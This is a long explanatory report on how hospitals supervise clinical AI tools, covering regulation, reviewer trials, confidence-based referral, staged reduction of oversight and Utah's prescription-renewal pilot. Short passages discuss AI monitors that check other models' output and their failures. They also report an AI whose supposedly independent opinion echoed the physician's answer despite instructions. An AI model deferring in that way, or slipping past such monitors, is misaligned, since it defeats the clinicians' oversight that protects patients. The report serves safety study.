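The FDA's rules determine whether software is a medical device, but not how many people should supervise it in a hospital. Software can be exempt from the device rules only if, among other things, a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose and intended patients, list the information it uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient.

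One of the FDA's examples shows how strict its rules can be. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The FDA still classifies it as a device because it doesn't give her enough information about which facts it took from the record, which of them mattered most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data.

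Software for urgent decisions fails the test however much it explains, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the explanation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, citing a single conference paper from 2004. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency moved its limit on urgent decisions from one criterion to another without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the agency's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape enforcement, but the FDA will oversee it as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

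The three tools come out differently:

- **Head-scan reader:** a device, because it analyses an image. A maker can't avoid this by feeding in the radiologist's written findings instead. The FDA also counts software as a device if it uses those findings to recommend a stroke drug or a transfer to a stroke centre.
- **Insulin-dose adviser:** a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.
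- **Drafting assistant:** it depends on the draft. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. If the software reads the image itself, the rules apply.

To decide whether software is exempt, the FDA asks whether a clinician *could* review the basis of a recommendation, so passing this test is no evidence that review works. The dermatologists who went along with wrong advice were free to disagree with it. Exempt software also reaches the hospital without FDA review, so more depends on the clinician. A hospital that connects such a tool to its ordering system and lets it act alone removes the clinician review that justified the exemption.

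In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. The comment period closed on October 19. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) describes the contents in detail, but the firm is a consultancy that helps manufacturers get clearance and has long argued for less testing before launch.

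The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis runs from giving general information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Advice about a cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. When the device acts without approval, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

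The grid is meant to show how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but a hospital can also use it, along with some of the finer points, to choose how much supervision a tool needs. An instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. Software for patients may rank as riskier because patients can't check the output. A tool that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm. The FDA would test whether software that carries out several steps stops for a person before doing anything irreversible.

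Federal clearance doesn't settle what state law requires. In a note on UpDoc, the law firm McGuireWoods lists human-in-the-loop requirements and state rules on the practice of medicine among the issues organisations must still address. Some states reserve particular decisions for people. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars insurers from using AI to decide, even partly, that care is not medically necessary, and requires a qualified human reviewer to make that decision. The ban applies only to refusals, where a mistake would deprive a patient of treatment.

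Two other laws from 2025 deal with care itself. Texas's Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates. An Illinois law forbids licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions by itself and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Utah, by contrast, granted a legal waiver for a pilot of autonomous prescription renewals. A hospital that works in several states has to check each state's rules, because these laws cover different decisions and professions.

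### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

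Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each medical output. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a hospital may put people on or over the loop if it can justify that. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match.

The 2024 text applied these duties to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A hospital about to sign a five-year contract should include Article 14's requirements, since the tool will still be in use when they take effect.

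### The AMA's framework for agentic AI

Laws set a floor, and professional bodies have begun to suggest how to choose above it. On October 13, 2026 the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading a test result, booking a scan and messaging the patient. It isn't binding. A National Law Review article by Kallur and a co-author quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA has users ask about four things:

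1. **Function.** What clinical task does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. **Evidence and risk.** What shows that it can do the task, and what happens if it fails? The worse the consequences, the more rigorous the review should be.
3. **Authority and oversight.** What may it do, under what conditions, and with what human or institutional oversight?
4. **Accountability.** Who answers for the risks and outcomes? The AMA would decide this by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

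The order is sensible because users look at the evidence for a tool before deciding what it may do alone. For example, a hospital might have good evidence that the agent that books scans reads test results correctly, but none that it picks the right scan. The hospital could then let the agent flag abnormal results alone but require a doctor to approve each booking. The AMA also wants users to revisit the second and third questions often, so a permission granted this year may need to change for next year's version.

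The framework is in slight tension with the policy the AMA's delegates adopted in June. According to the AMA, that policy holds that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In October the association said that authority and oversight can change as the evidence changes. The two positions are compatible if AI can be given more authority but never enough to decide alone. Without that limit, the AMA will eventually have to choose between them.

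### Whether a clinician must always decide

The case for limiting AI's autonomy rests on patients' values and on accountability. A framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society sets out physicians' lasting responsibilities, the first of which includes making decisions that reflect the patient's goals and circumstances. The two organizations don't want to preserve every task that physicians do today, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* goes further, proposing "redlines" around some clinical decisions that would stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because performing like a physician doesn't make AI accountable like one.

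TechTarget also reports the opposite view, from a viewpoint article in the medical journal *JAMA*. Its writers expect AI alone to give better care on cognitive tasks than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose practice, and they think AI will be ready for "maybe many" such workflows by 2030. Two of them, the head of the AI care company Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla, have a financial interest in the forecast coming true. That doesn't make it wrong, and MIRA has already beaten physicians in simulated cases.

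Another objection holds even if AI gets no better. If a doctor signs 90 drafted replies a day and catches three errors in ten, the rest go out under her name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. American courts generally judge malpractice by whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonable doctor would have given. That standard may protect her when nobody could have seen the error, but she still has to go through the claim, and a lawyer who knows the right answer can make almost any error look like one she could have seen.

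The accountability argument shows that somebody must answer for a tool's errors, but not that it should be whoever clicked "approve". No GP could have found the coding fault in QRISK2 by looking at a patient's score. Under the AMA's rule, most of the accountability would fall on the companies that controlled the software and could have tested the link. The same rule would make a hospital answerable if it gave a doctor 20 seconds per draft, since the hospital set her workload.

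The argument from values is stronger but covers fewer decisions. It applies to whether an elderly patient should have cancer treatment, but not to whether a scan shows bleeding. A law requiring a clinician to decide in both cases would protect the first patient's interests, but it might harm the second patient if the clinician were less accurate than the software.

A hospital often can't wait for this argument to be settled, because local law already requires a clinician to decide. In that case, it should find out which of the tool's errors the clinician catches. If she catches very few, the hospital needs another safeguard, and it should state in writing that it doesn't expect her to catch errors she can't see. That statement won't stop a patient from suing her, but the hospital can promise to cover the cost if she followed its procedure. Clinicians should ask for that promise before they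 agree to supervise the tool.

### Writing the decision down

The record of a decision about supervision has to state who watches the system, what they look for and what they may do if they find it. "A clinician will oversee the system" is not a decision, because nobody could tell from it whether the oversight had happened.

| Who watches | What for | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes nurse on duty, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | Reports of low blood sugar; patients with no readings for two days | Can pause one patient's instructions at once, without asking a doctor |
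| On-call doctor, overnight | Emergencies that the nurse's line passes on | Can pause one patient's instructions, or the whole service |
| The patient's own clinician, weekly | Doses that have risen by more than 10%; doses within 4 units of the maximum | Can change the plan or end it |
| Lead pharmacist, monthly and after each update | A random sample of instructions; notices of changes from the manufacturer | Can stop new patients from joining, and suspend the service |

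Below the table, the hospital should record the evidence for its choice, including any detection rate it has measured, and the date the permission expires unless renewed. It should also list what nobody monitors. In this example, no one looks at a patient's readings between weekly reviews unless the patient reports a problem or stops sending readings. The managers should decide explicitly whether the dose limits make this acceptable.

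The last column is the most likely to be wrong. A nurse may have permission to pause the service but no password, or may know that pausing it would leave 500 people not knowing how much insulin to take. The record therefore needs a fallback, such as a printed plan that lists the dose each patient should stay on and whom to call. Before the first patient starts, the on-call doctor should test the arrangement by suspending the service once at night, with nobody from the software team in the building.

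## Setting up reviews that catch errors

A hospital that requires a person to approve each output still has to decide how the review works. The physicians in Biro's study could edit any draft but let most of the errors through, so permission to correct a tool's output isn't enough. The table lists the main choices. Each can fail without anyone complaining, but most failures leave evidence in the software's logs.

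| Choice | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician answers before seeing the tool's output | Her opinion is independent, and the hospital can record it | She types anything to get to the output | First answers that take seconds or are always vague |
| The screen shows the evidence behind an output | She can check a claim instead of judging how plausible it sounds | She reads the explanation and not the record | Nobody opens the source documents |
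| The reviewer has protected time and can stop an output | She can act on a doubt | The queue grows and she speeds up | Review times and rejections fall on busy days |
| The tool refers only some cases | She spends her time where errors are likely | Errors turn up in cases that nobody reviews | Incidents, or errors in a random sample of unreferred cases |
| A third person settles disagreements | Neither the doctor nor the tool wins by default | Disagreeing means more work, so she stops | Disagreements drop soon after the rule begins |

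### Whether the clinician answers first

A clinician who has seen a tool's answer can't judge the case as if she hadn't. If she writes down her own answer first, her judgment is independent, and the hospital also learns which of the tool's errors she would have caught unaided and which correct opinions she changed after seeing the tool's answer. But she has to work up every case in full.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others answered first and could then revise. In both groups, the software could also summarise its disagreements with the physician and critique each diagnosis. Two physicians scored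 the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better.

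The trial didn't test whether seeing the AI first helps physicians catch its errors, which would have required planted errors. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so anything that drew them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The trial does show one advantage of having physicians answer first, which is that a record of their original answers makes it possible to count the cases where they did worse after seeing the AI's analysis. Among the 146 cases in that group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12.

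In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent opinion tended to follow theirs, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should send the software only the case and reveal both answers once both are complete.

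*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that did include wrong advice. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. Because a right answer in that block meant rejecting the AI's, these figures also show how often physicians caught its errors, and committing first did not raise that rate.

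One possible reason is that the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and pictures in that block, which would have made the physicians' own first opinions less reliable too. (The trial tested a single skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and real tools rarely fail so abruptly.) Answering first therefore makes most sense for tasks that clinicians do well unaided. For other tasks, a hospital could require clinicians to answer first in one case out of ten, which would provide the data without doubling everyone's work.

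### What the reviewer sees

Clinicians often ask to see how a tool reached its answer, but tests of whether explanations help them catch errors have been discouraging. In Jabbour's experiment, pictures explaining the AI's answer didn't protect clinicians from biased advice. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis after seeing a language model's explanations, which contained a fair number of errors.

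An explanation that makes a reviewer agree with a tool more often can reduce the total number of errors even though she misses more of the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer corrects 60% of them but spoils 4% of the correct outputs. That leaves 58 errors, more than with no review. With a persuasive explanation, she corrects only 40% of the tool's errors but spoils 2% of its correct outputs, which leaves 49. She now misses 30 of the tool's errors instead of 20. If those ten extra misses include a dangerous drug combination, the explanation has made the review worse at the job the hospital wanted it for. A hospital should therefore test reviewers on outputs with planted errors, with and without the explanation, and report separately the share of errors they correct and the share of correct outputs they spoil.

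An explanation helps more when it makes a claim the reviewer can check. One physician in Everett's trial noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician could find this mistake by checking the recorded temperature, without following the AI's reasoning. A good review screen puts the relevant measurement beside the claim, with the time it was taken and a link to the original record. It should also list missing information, such as a kidney test that hasn't been done.

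Wang and colleagues likewise recommend screens that show uncertainty and make output easier to check. In the studies they pooled, language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. Reviewers also want to be able to challenge what they see. Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, interviewed seven cancer-imaging experts and found that their trust in AI depended less on their general attitude to it than on experiences in which they could contest its results. Seven people are too few to represent a profession, but many other reviewers would probably also find a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" inadequate.

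### Time, authority and Google's g-AMIE study

In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional limits often reduce human review to quick approvals that reassure people without protecting them. One response is to let the doctor review the case later, when she has time, instead of supervising the software live.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test of physician review using g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that questions a patient but must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. The system then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

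Actors played patients by text in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and another group of physicians rated the results.

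| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations that kept to the ban on advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

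The reviewers got the best drafts from g-AMIE and improved them the least. Their edits made the diagnosis better in four of its 60 cases and worse in 13. The scoring may explain part of this, because reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, which the raters may have valued. But the same reviewers consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had made up. They could check the facts in a note against the transcript beside it, but they had nothing as definite to check a revised diagnosis against.

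Review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, and reviewers found it mentally demanding. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take 12. A hospital that allows two minutes can't expect the same results as this study. It also shouldn't assume that AI will free up the time elsewhere, since Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving in the three studies that measured it.

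Several reviewers also said in interviews that they needed more flexible ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly. A doctor who suspects appendicitis from a transcript should be able to phone the patient, not just send a message or request an appointment. Vedadi and colleagues describe a live alternative, a chat service called Mo, in which a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. That gives the doctor more power to prevent harm, but the service can only handle as many patients as the doctors on duty can follow.

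The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in questioning patients without advising them. Software scored the diagnoses, and Google was testing its own system. On the other hand, g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well behind the best models. A better model would probably make fewer errors in its drafts, and the reviewers might have even less to add.

### What happens when the reviewer disagrees

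When a doctor corrects a draft message, her version replaces it, but an AI agent continues working on the case, so it also needs to receive her correction. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens next by replaying 300 patient cases to AI systems in stages. At each stage, a system had only the information that clinicians could have had at the time.

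A system can reach a correct diagnosis despite making dangerous decisions along the way. Among cases from a Chinese teaching hospital in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of these cases, but 35% of those successes still included a potentially harmful decision. A doctor who reviews only the final diagnosis would miss all of these errors, so hospitals should review the decisions themselves, including the decision to send the patient home.

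To test corrections, Chen and colleagues stopped each case at the system's first serious error and continued it in four ways:

- **No correction:** the system carried on.
- **Rejection alone:** a message told the system that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider.
- **Structured correction:** a message set out the problem, the right action and the reason for it.
- **Correction in prose:** the same content, written as ordinary text.

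Physicians rated 150 of these errors and what followed, without knowing which continuation had received which message.

| | Rejection alone | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the error at the next stage | 25% | 74% |
| It fixed the error and its new decision was sound enough to defend, with no serious potential harm | 15% | 56% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared within two stages | 20% | 30% |

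Ordinary prose worked as well as the structured form, with 73% of errors fixed. A "reject" button with no space to give a reason would have left three-quarters of the errors uncorrected.

The rise in new problems is more surprising. Faulty corrections rarely caused them. Claims that the new evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction, compared with 13% after a rejection. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying a correction after the patient's situation had changed. For example, a doctor might tell an agent to withhold a blood thinner because the patient is bleeding, and the agent might still withhold it two days after the bleeding stops. A correction should therefore state when it expires, such as "until the next blood count", and somebody should review at least the next two decisions.

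The researchers supplied the corrections themselves, so these results show how AI systems respond to good corrections but don't measure how often doctors would notice the errors. No real patient received the treatment. Still, correcting with a reason was clearly better than rejecting without one, despite the new problems.

The hospital also needs a rule for cases in which the doctor may be wrong. When a tool is more accurate than its reviewer, it will usually be right in more of their disagreements, as it was in the MIRA calculation. A workable rule lets the doctor overrule the tool at once if she can point to a fact that it lacked or got wrong. Otherwise she asks a colleague, and the patient gets the safer of the two options in the meantime. The colleague should answer before hearing either opinion, because pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. Bokov and colleagues note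 this effect in discussions between AI agents, and it can occur among doctors too.

### Referring cases by confidence

A reviewer doesn't have to see every case. Many tools calculate how likely each output is to be right, and a hospital can let the tool handle cases where that likelihood is high and pass the rest to a person. If a tool processes 1,000 cases a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. Reviewing only 20% takes under seven hours, or about 13 if those cases are harder and take four minutes each.

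The number of errors that get through depends on whether the scores pick out the right cases. The table uses the tool that is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and introduces errors into 2% of correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 cases | Review everything | Refer 20%, with informative scores | Refer 20%, with uninformative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | 33 | 7 | 7 |
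| Tool errors among the reviewed cases | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 21 | 6 |
| Tool errors in cases nobody reviews | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Errors left at the end | 39 | 32 | 48 |

With informative scores, referral leaves fewer errors than full review for a fifth of the work, because the reviewer sees far fewer correct outputs that she could change by mistake. This estimate may be optimistic, since cases that are hard for the tool are often hard for her too. But even if she caught only 40% of the errors in the referred cases, the total would be 39 errors, the same as with full review. With uninformative scores, referral is no better than picking cases at random, and the hospital ends up with only two fewer errors than with no review.

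Referral can't catch an error that the tool makes with high confidence. In the middle column, 15 patients a day get a wrong output that no reviewer has seen. These errors can also be the most serious, because a score reflects only the information the tool has. If nobody recorded that a patient takes warfarin, a tool may conclude with a very high score that a new antibiotic is safe. The hospital should therefore refer some cases whatever their score, such as those with missing data, dangerous medicines or patients unlike those in the tool's tests.

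Before relying on the scores, the hospital should check them against cases with known answers. Of the outputs scored at 99% confidence, about 99 in every 100 should be right. If a sample of 300 high-confidence cases contains no errors, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, because a tool with a 1% error rate would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Staff should also watch the share of cases referred for human review. If it drops from 20% to 12% in a busy week, somebody may have lowered the threshold to clear the queue. The hospital has to keep sampling the unreferred cases after launch.

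Bokov and colleagues cite work in which a system that could decline to answer uncertain cases gave more reliable diagnoses from medical text. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot in India that answers questions from community health workers who have had only a few weeks of training. When it can't answer, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Their answers also go into the chatbot's knowledge base, so referrals gradually make the tool more useful.

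Larger-scale evidence from breast screening supports a more cautious division of work. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, software scored mammograms for risk, and one radiologist instead of the usual two read most of the lower-risk ones. Radiologists' reading work fell by about 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5, with no important increase in false positives, according to Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an Arabic news article. These results support less human review for some patients, but they don't show what would happen if nobody looked at the low-risk images.

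### The belief that somebody else has checked

Adding a second check can make people less careful about the first. *What are the unintended patient safety consequences of healthcare technologies?* (Abdelaziz, Garfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on five focus groups in the UK with 29 patients and members of the public and 11 health professionals. One professional recalled a nurse saying that "somebody must have checked it or the system would tell me" if something was wrong. The nurse was relying on a colleague and the software to catch errors, but her colleague might have been counting on her to do so, and the software might have been designed to need her check.

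Health professionals in the groups said that some patients made a similar assumption. These patients entered worrying symptoms into an app and didn't contact anyone, because they believed a clinician would see the entry and act on it. Abdelaziz and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication". The discussions took place before generative AI came into wide use and can't show how often such misunderstandings happen, but they do show how patients can go without help while everyone involved believes someone is monitoring them.

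Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60 of every 100 errors. If a second, equally careful reviewer misses errors independently of the first, only 16 will get past both. But if each is less careful because the other is also checking, and catches only 30%, then 49 errors will get past both, more than the 40 that one careful reviewer would miss.

To prevent this, the hospital can give each person something different to check and show on the screen what they have done. "Pharmacist checked the dose at 10:40; nobody has checked allergies" is much more useful than a green tick. An app for patients should say when a clinician will next read their entries and whom to call before then. The hospital can test this arrangement by planting errors. If the first reviewer catches fewer errors after the second one starts, the hospital may be getting less protection from two reviewers than it had from one.

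### Automated help for reviewers

A commentary in *Nature*, reported in October 2026, argued for automated monitors that support human reviewers. Software can check every output at any hour and direct a reviewer to the few that look suspicious, which no pharmacist could do for 1,000 cases a day. Some monitors are simple rules, such as an alarm for any dose above a maximum, and others are AI models that check another model's output. In g-AMIE, a separate AI agent screened each reply for medical advice before the patient saw it and could rewrite it up to three times. Raters still found possible advice in 10% of the consultations, though none that they considered definite.

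Monitoring can also reveal a decline in a tool's accuracy that people miss. In the heart-sound trial, only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked. Counting the AI's errors would have made the decline obvious, provided somebody could supply the right answers. If a tool is right 90% of the time, fewer than one in 1,000 batches of 20 cases would contain eight or more errors by chance.

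Judging whether a medical decision is dangerous is much harder to automate. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate the same decisions as their physicians. The model classed 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians, and the kappa between them was only 0.21. For every 100 decisions, those figures imply that the model flagged about 17 of the 23 or 24 that the physicians considered unsafe, along with 33 that they didn't. A reviewer who followed its flags would read half of the cases, find that two flags in three were false, and still miss more than a quarter of the unsafe decisions. (The physicians' ratings are an imperfect standard, since ten clinical annotators who rated the same 50 errors for harm agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.)

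A monitor built on the same model as the tool may repeat the tool's mistakes, so the hospital should prefer one that uses different data or a different method. For example, a rule that compares each prescription with the pharmacy's dispensing records could find warfarin that nobody entered on the ward.

The monitor can also mislead people when it flags nothing. Readers in the mammogram experiment seem to have taken an unmarked film as reassurance, and a reviewer could easily do the same with an unflagged prescription. When a hospital tests its reviewers with planted errors, it should include some that the monitor doesn't flag, to see whether the reviewers still catch them.

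## Reducing supervision in stages and restoring it

Reviewing every output takes time and can add errors, so a hospital will want to reduce review once a tool has a good record. It can do this in stages if it decides beforehand what the tool must achieve at each stage and what would require more review again. Utah is trying this approach with prescription renewals, and the results so far show how hard it is to tell when a tool is ready for less supervision.

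### Utah's three phases

Doctronic, an AI company, makes the software. To renew a long-term medicine, a patient proves her identity, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The software also checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It handles renewals for about 190 medicines, but may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

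The phases appear in Schedule B of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
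| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | Afterwards |

Press accounts differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

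The biggest change comes between phases one and two, when wrong renewals start to reach patients before a physician has seen them. Schedule B sets no deadline for the later review. If the review took three weeks, a patient could take an unsuitable medicine that whole time.

In July 2026 Doctronic expected its pilot to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But in October a physician still had to approve every renewal, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement ran for 12 months with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so phase one took up nearly all of the first term.

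### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, based on a small sample. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the physician thought 69% of those escalations were appropriate and the rest overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that physicians who disagreed with a renewal wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

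| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | 655 | 65 |
| **AI escalates** | 87 | 193 |

The right-hand column matters most for safety. Physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the AI escalated 193 of them, or 75%. It would have renewed the other quarter. (Cohen's kappa for this table is about 0.61.)

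Even these figures may overstate the tool's performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI's questions didn't cover a recent fall, the physician wouldn't know about it and would probably agree with the renewal.

The state also reported that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information, not the renewals the first had accepted. This second review could raise the agreement rate above the first physician's 91% but not lower it. If the second physician had decided at random, with even odds, the expected rate would have been 95.5%.

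A fair second review would mix the disputed renewals with a random sample of the accepted ones and hide the first physician's decision. It might well show that physicians often disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If physicians do often disagree, one physician's opinion is a weak standard, and the state also needs to know what happened to the patients.

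Schedule B lists what to measure before supervision falls, including the agreement rate and the share of requests that the AI approves, but gives no pass marks. Utah's newer agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels, sets them. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and must never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient can't have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic would fail the 95% test on its 91% figure but pass on its 97% figure, so a hospital that sets a pass mark should also state how it will count disagreements.

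### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors. If each case has a probability *p* of containing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest error rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

At that rate, 1,000 renewals a month would include 12 serious errors. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, unless there are very few cases.

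| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matters because 250 patients don't all take the same medicine. If only ten of them take a blood thinner, an error-free record is weak evidence that the software can renew blood thinners safely. This is a good reason to set a threshold for each class of medicine, as the press account reported. If a class has too few patients to reach its threshold, physicians can keep approving those renewals while the software handles the rest.

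The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch 60%, the true error rate could be as high as 2% even when they find no errors in 250 cases. If they catch 30%, roughly the share physicians caught in drafted messages in Biro's study, the rate could be as high as 4%. Planted errors are therefore worth including in phase one, when a physician still sees every case, to measure how often reviewers catch them.

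Later patients may also differ from the first 250. People who try a new AI service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who join later because their pharmacist recommends it. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the pilot's users differ from other patients.

Phase two would provide much better evidence. With no serious errors among all 1,250 patients, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall to 0.24%. But most of that evidence would come from renewals that physicians could no longer stop in advance. A cautious state or hospital could get the same evidence by extending phase one, though this would take more physician time.

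### The medical board's objections

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and assess whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

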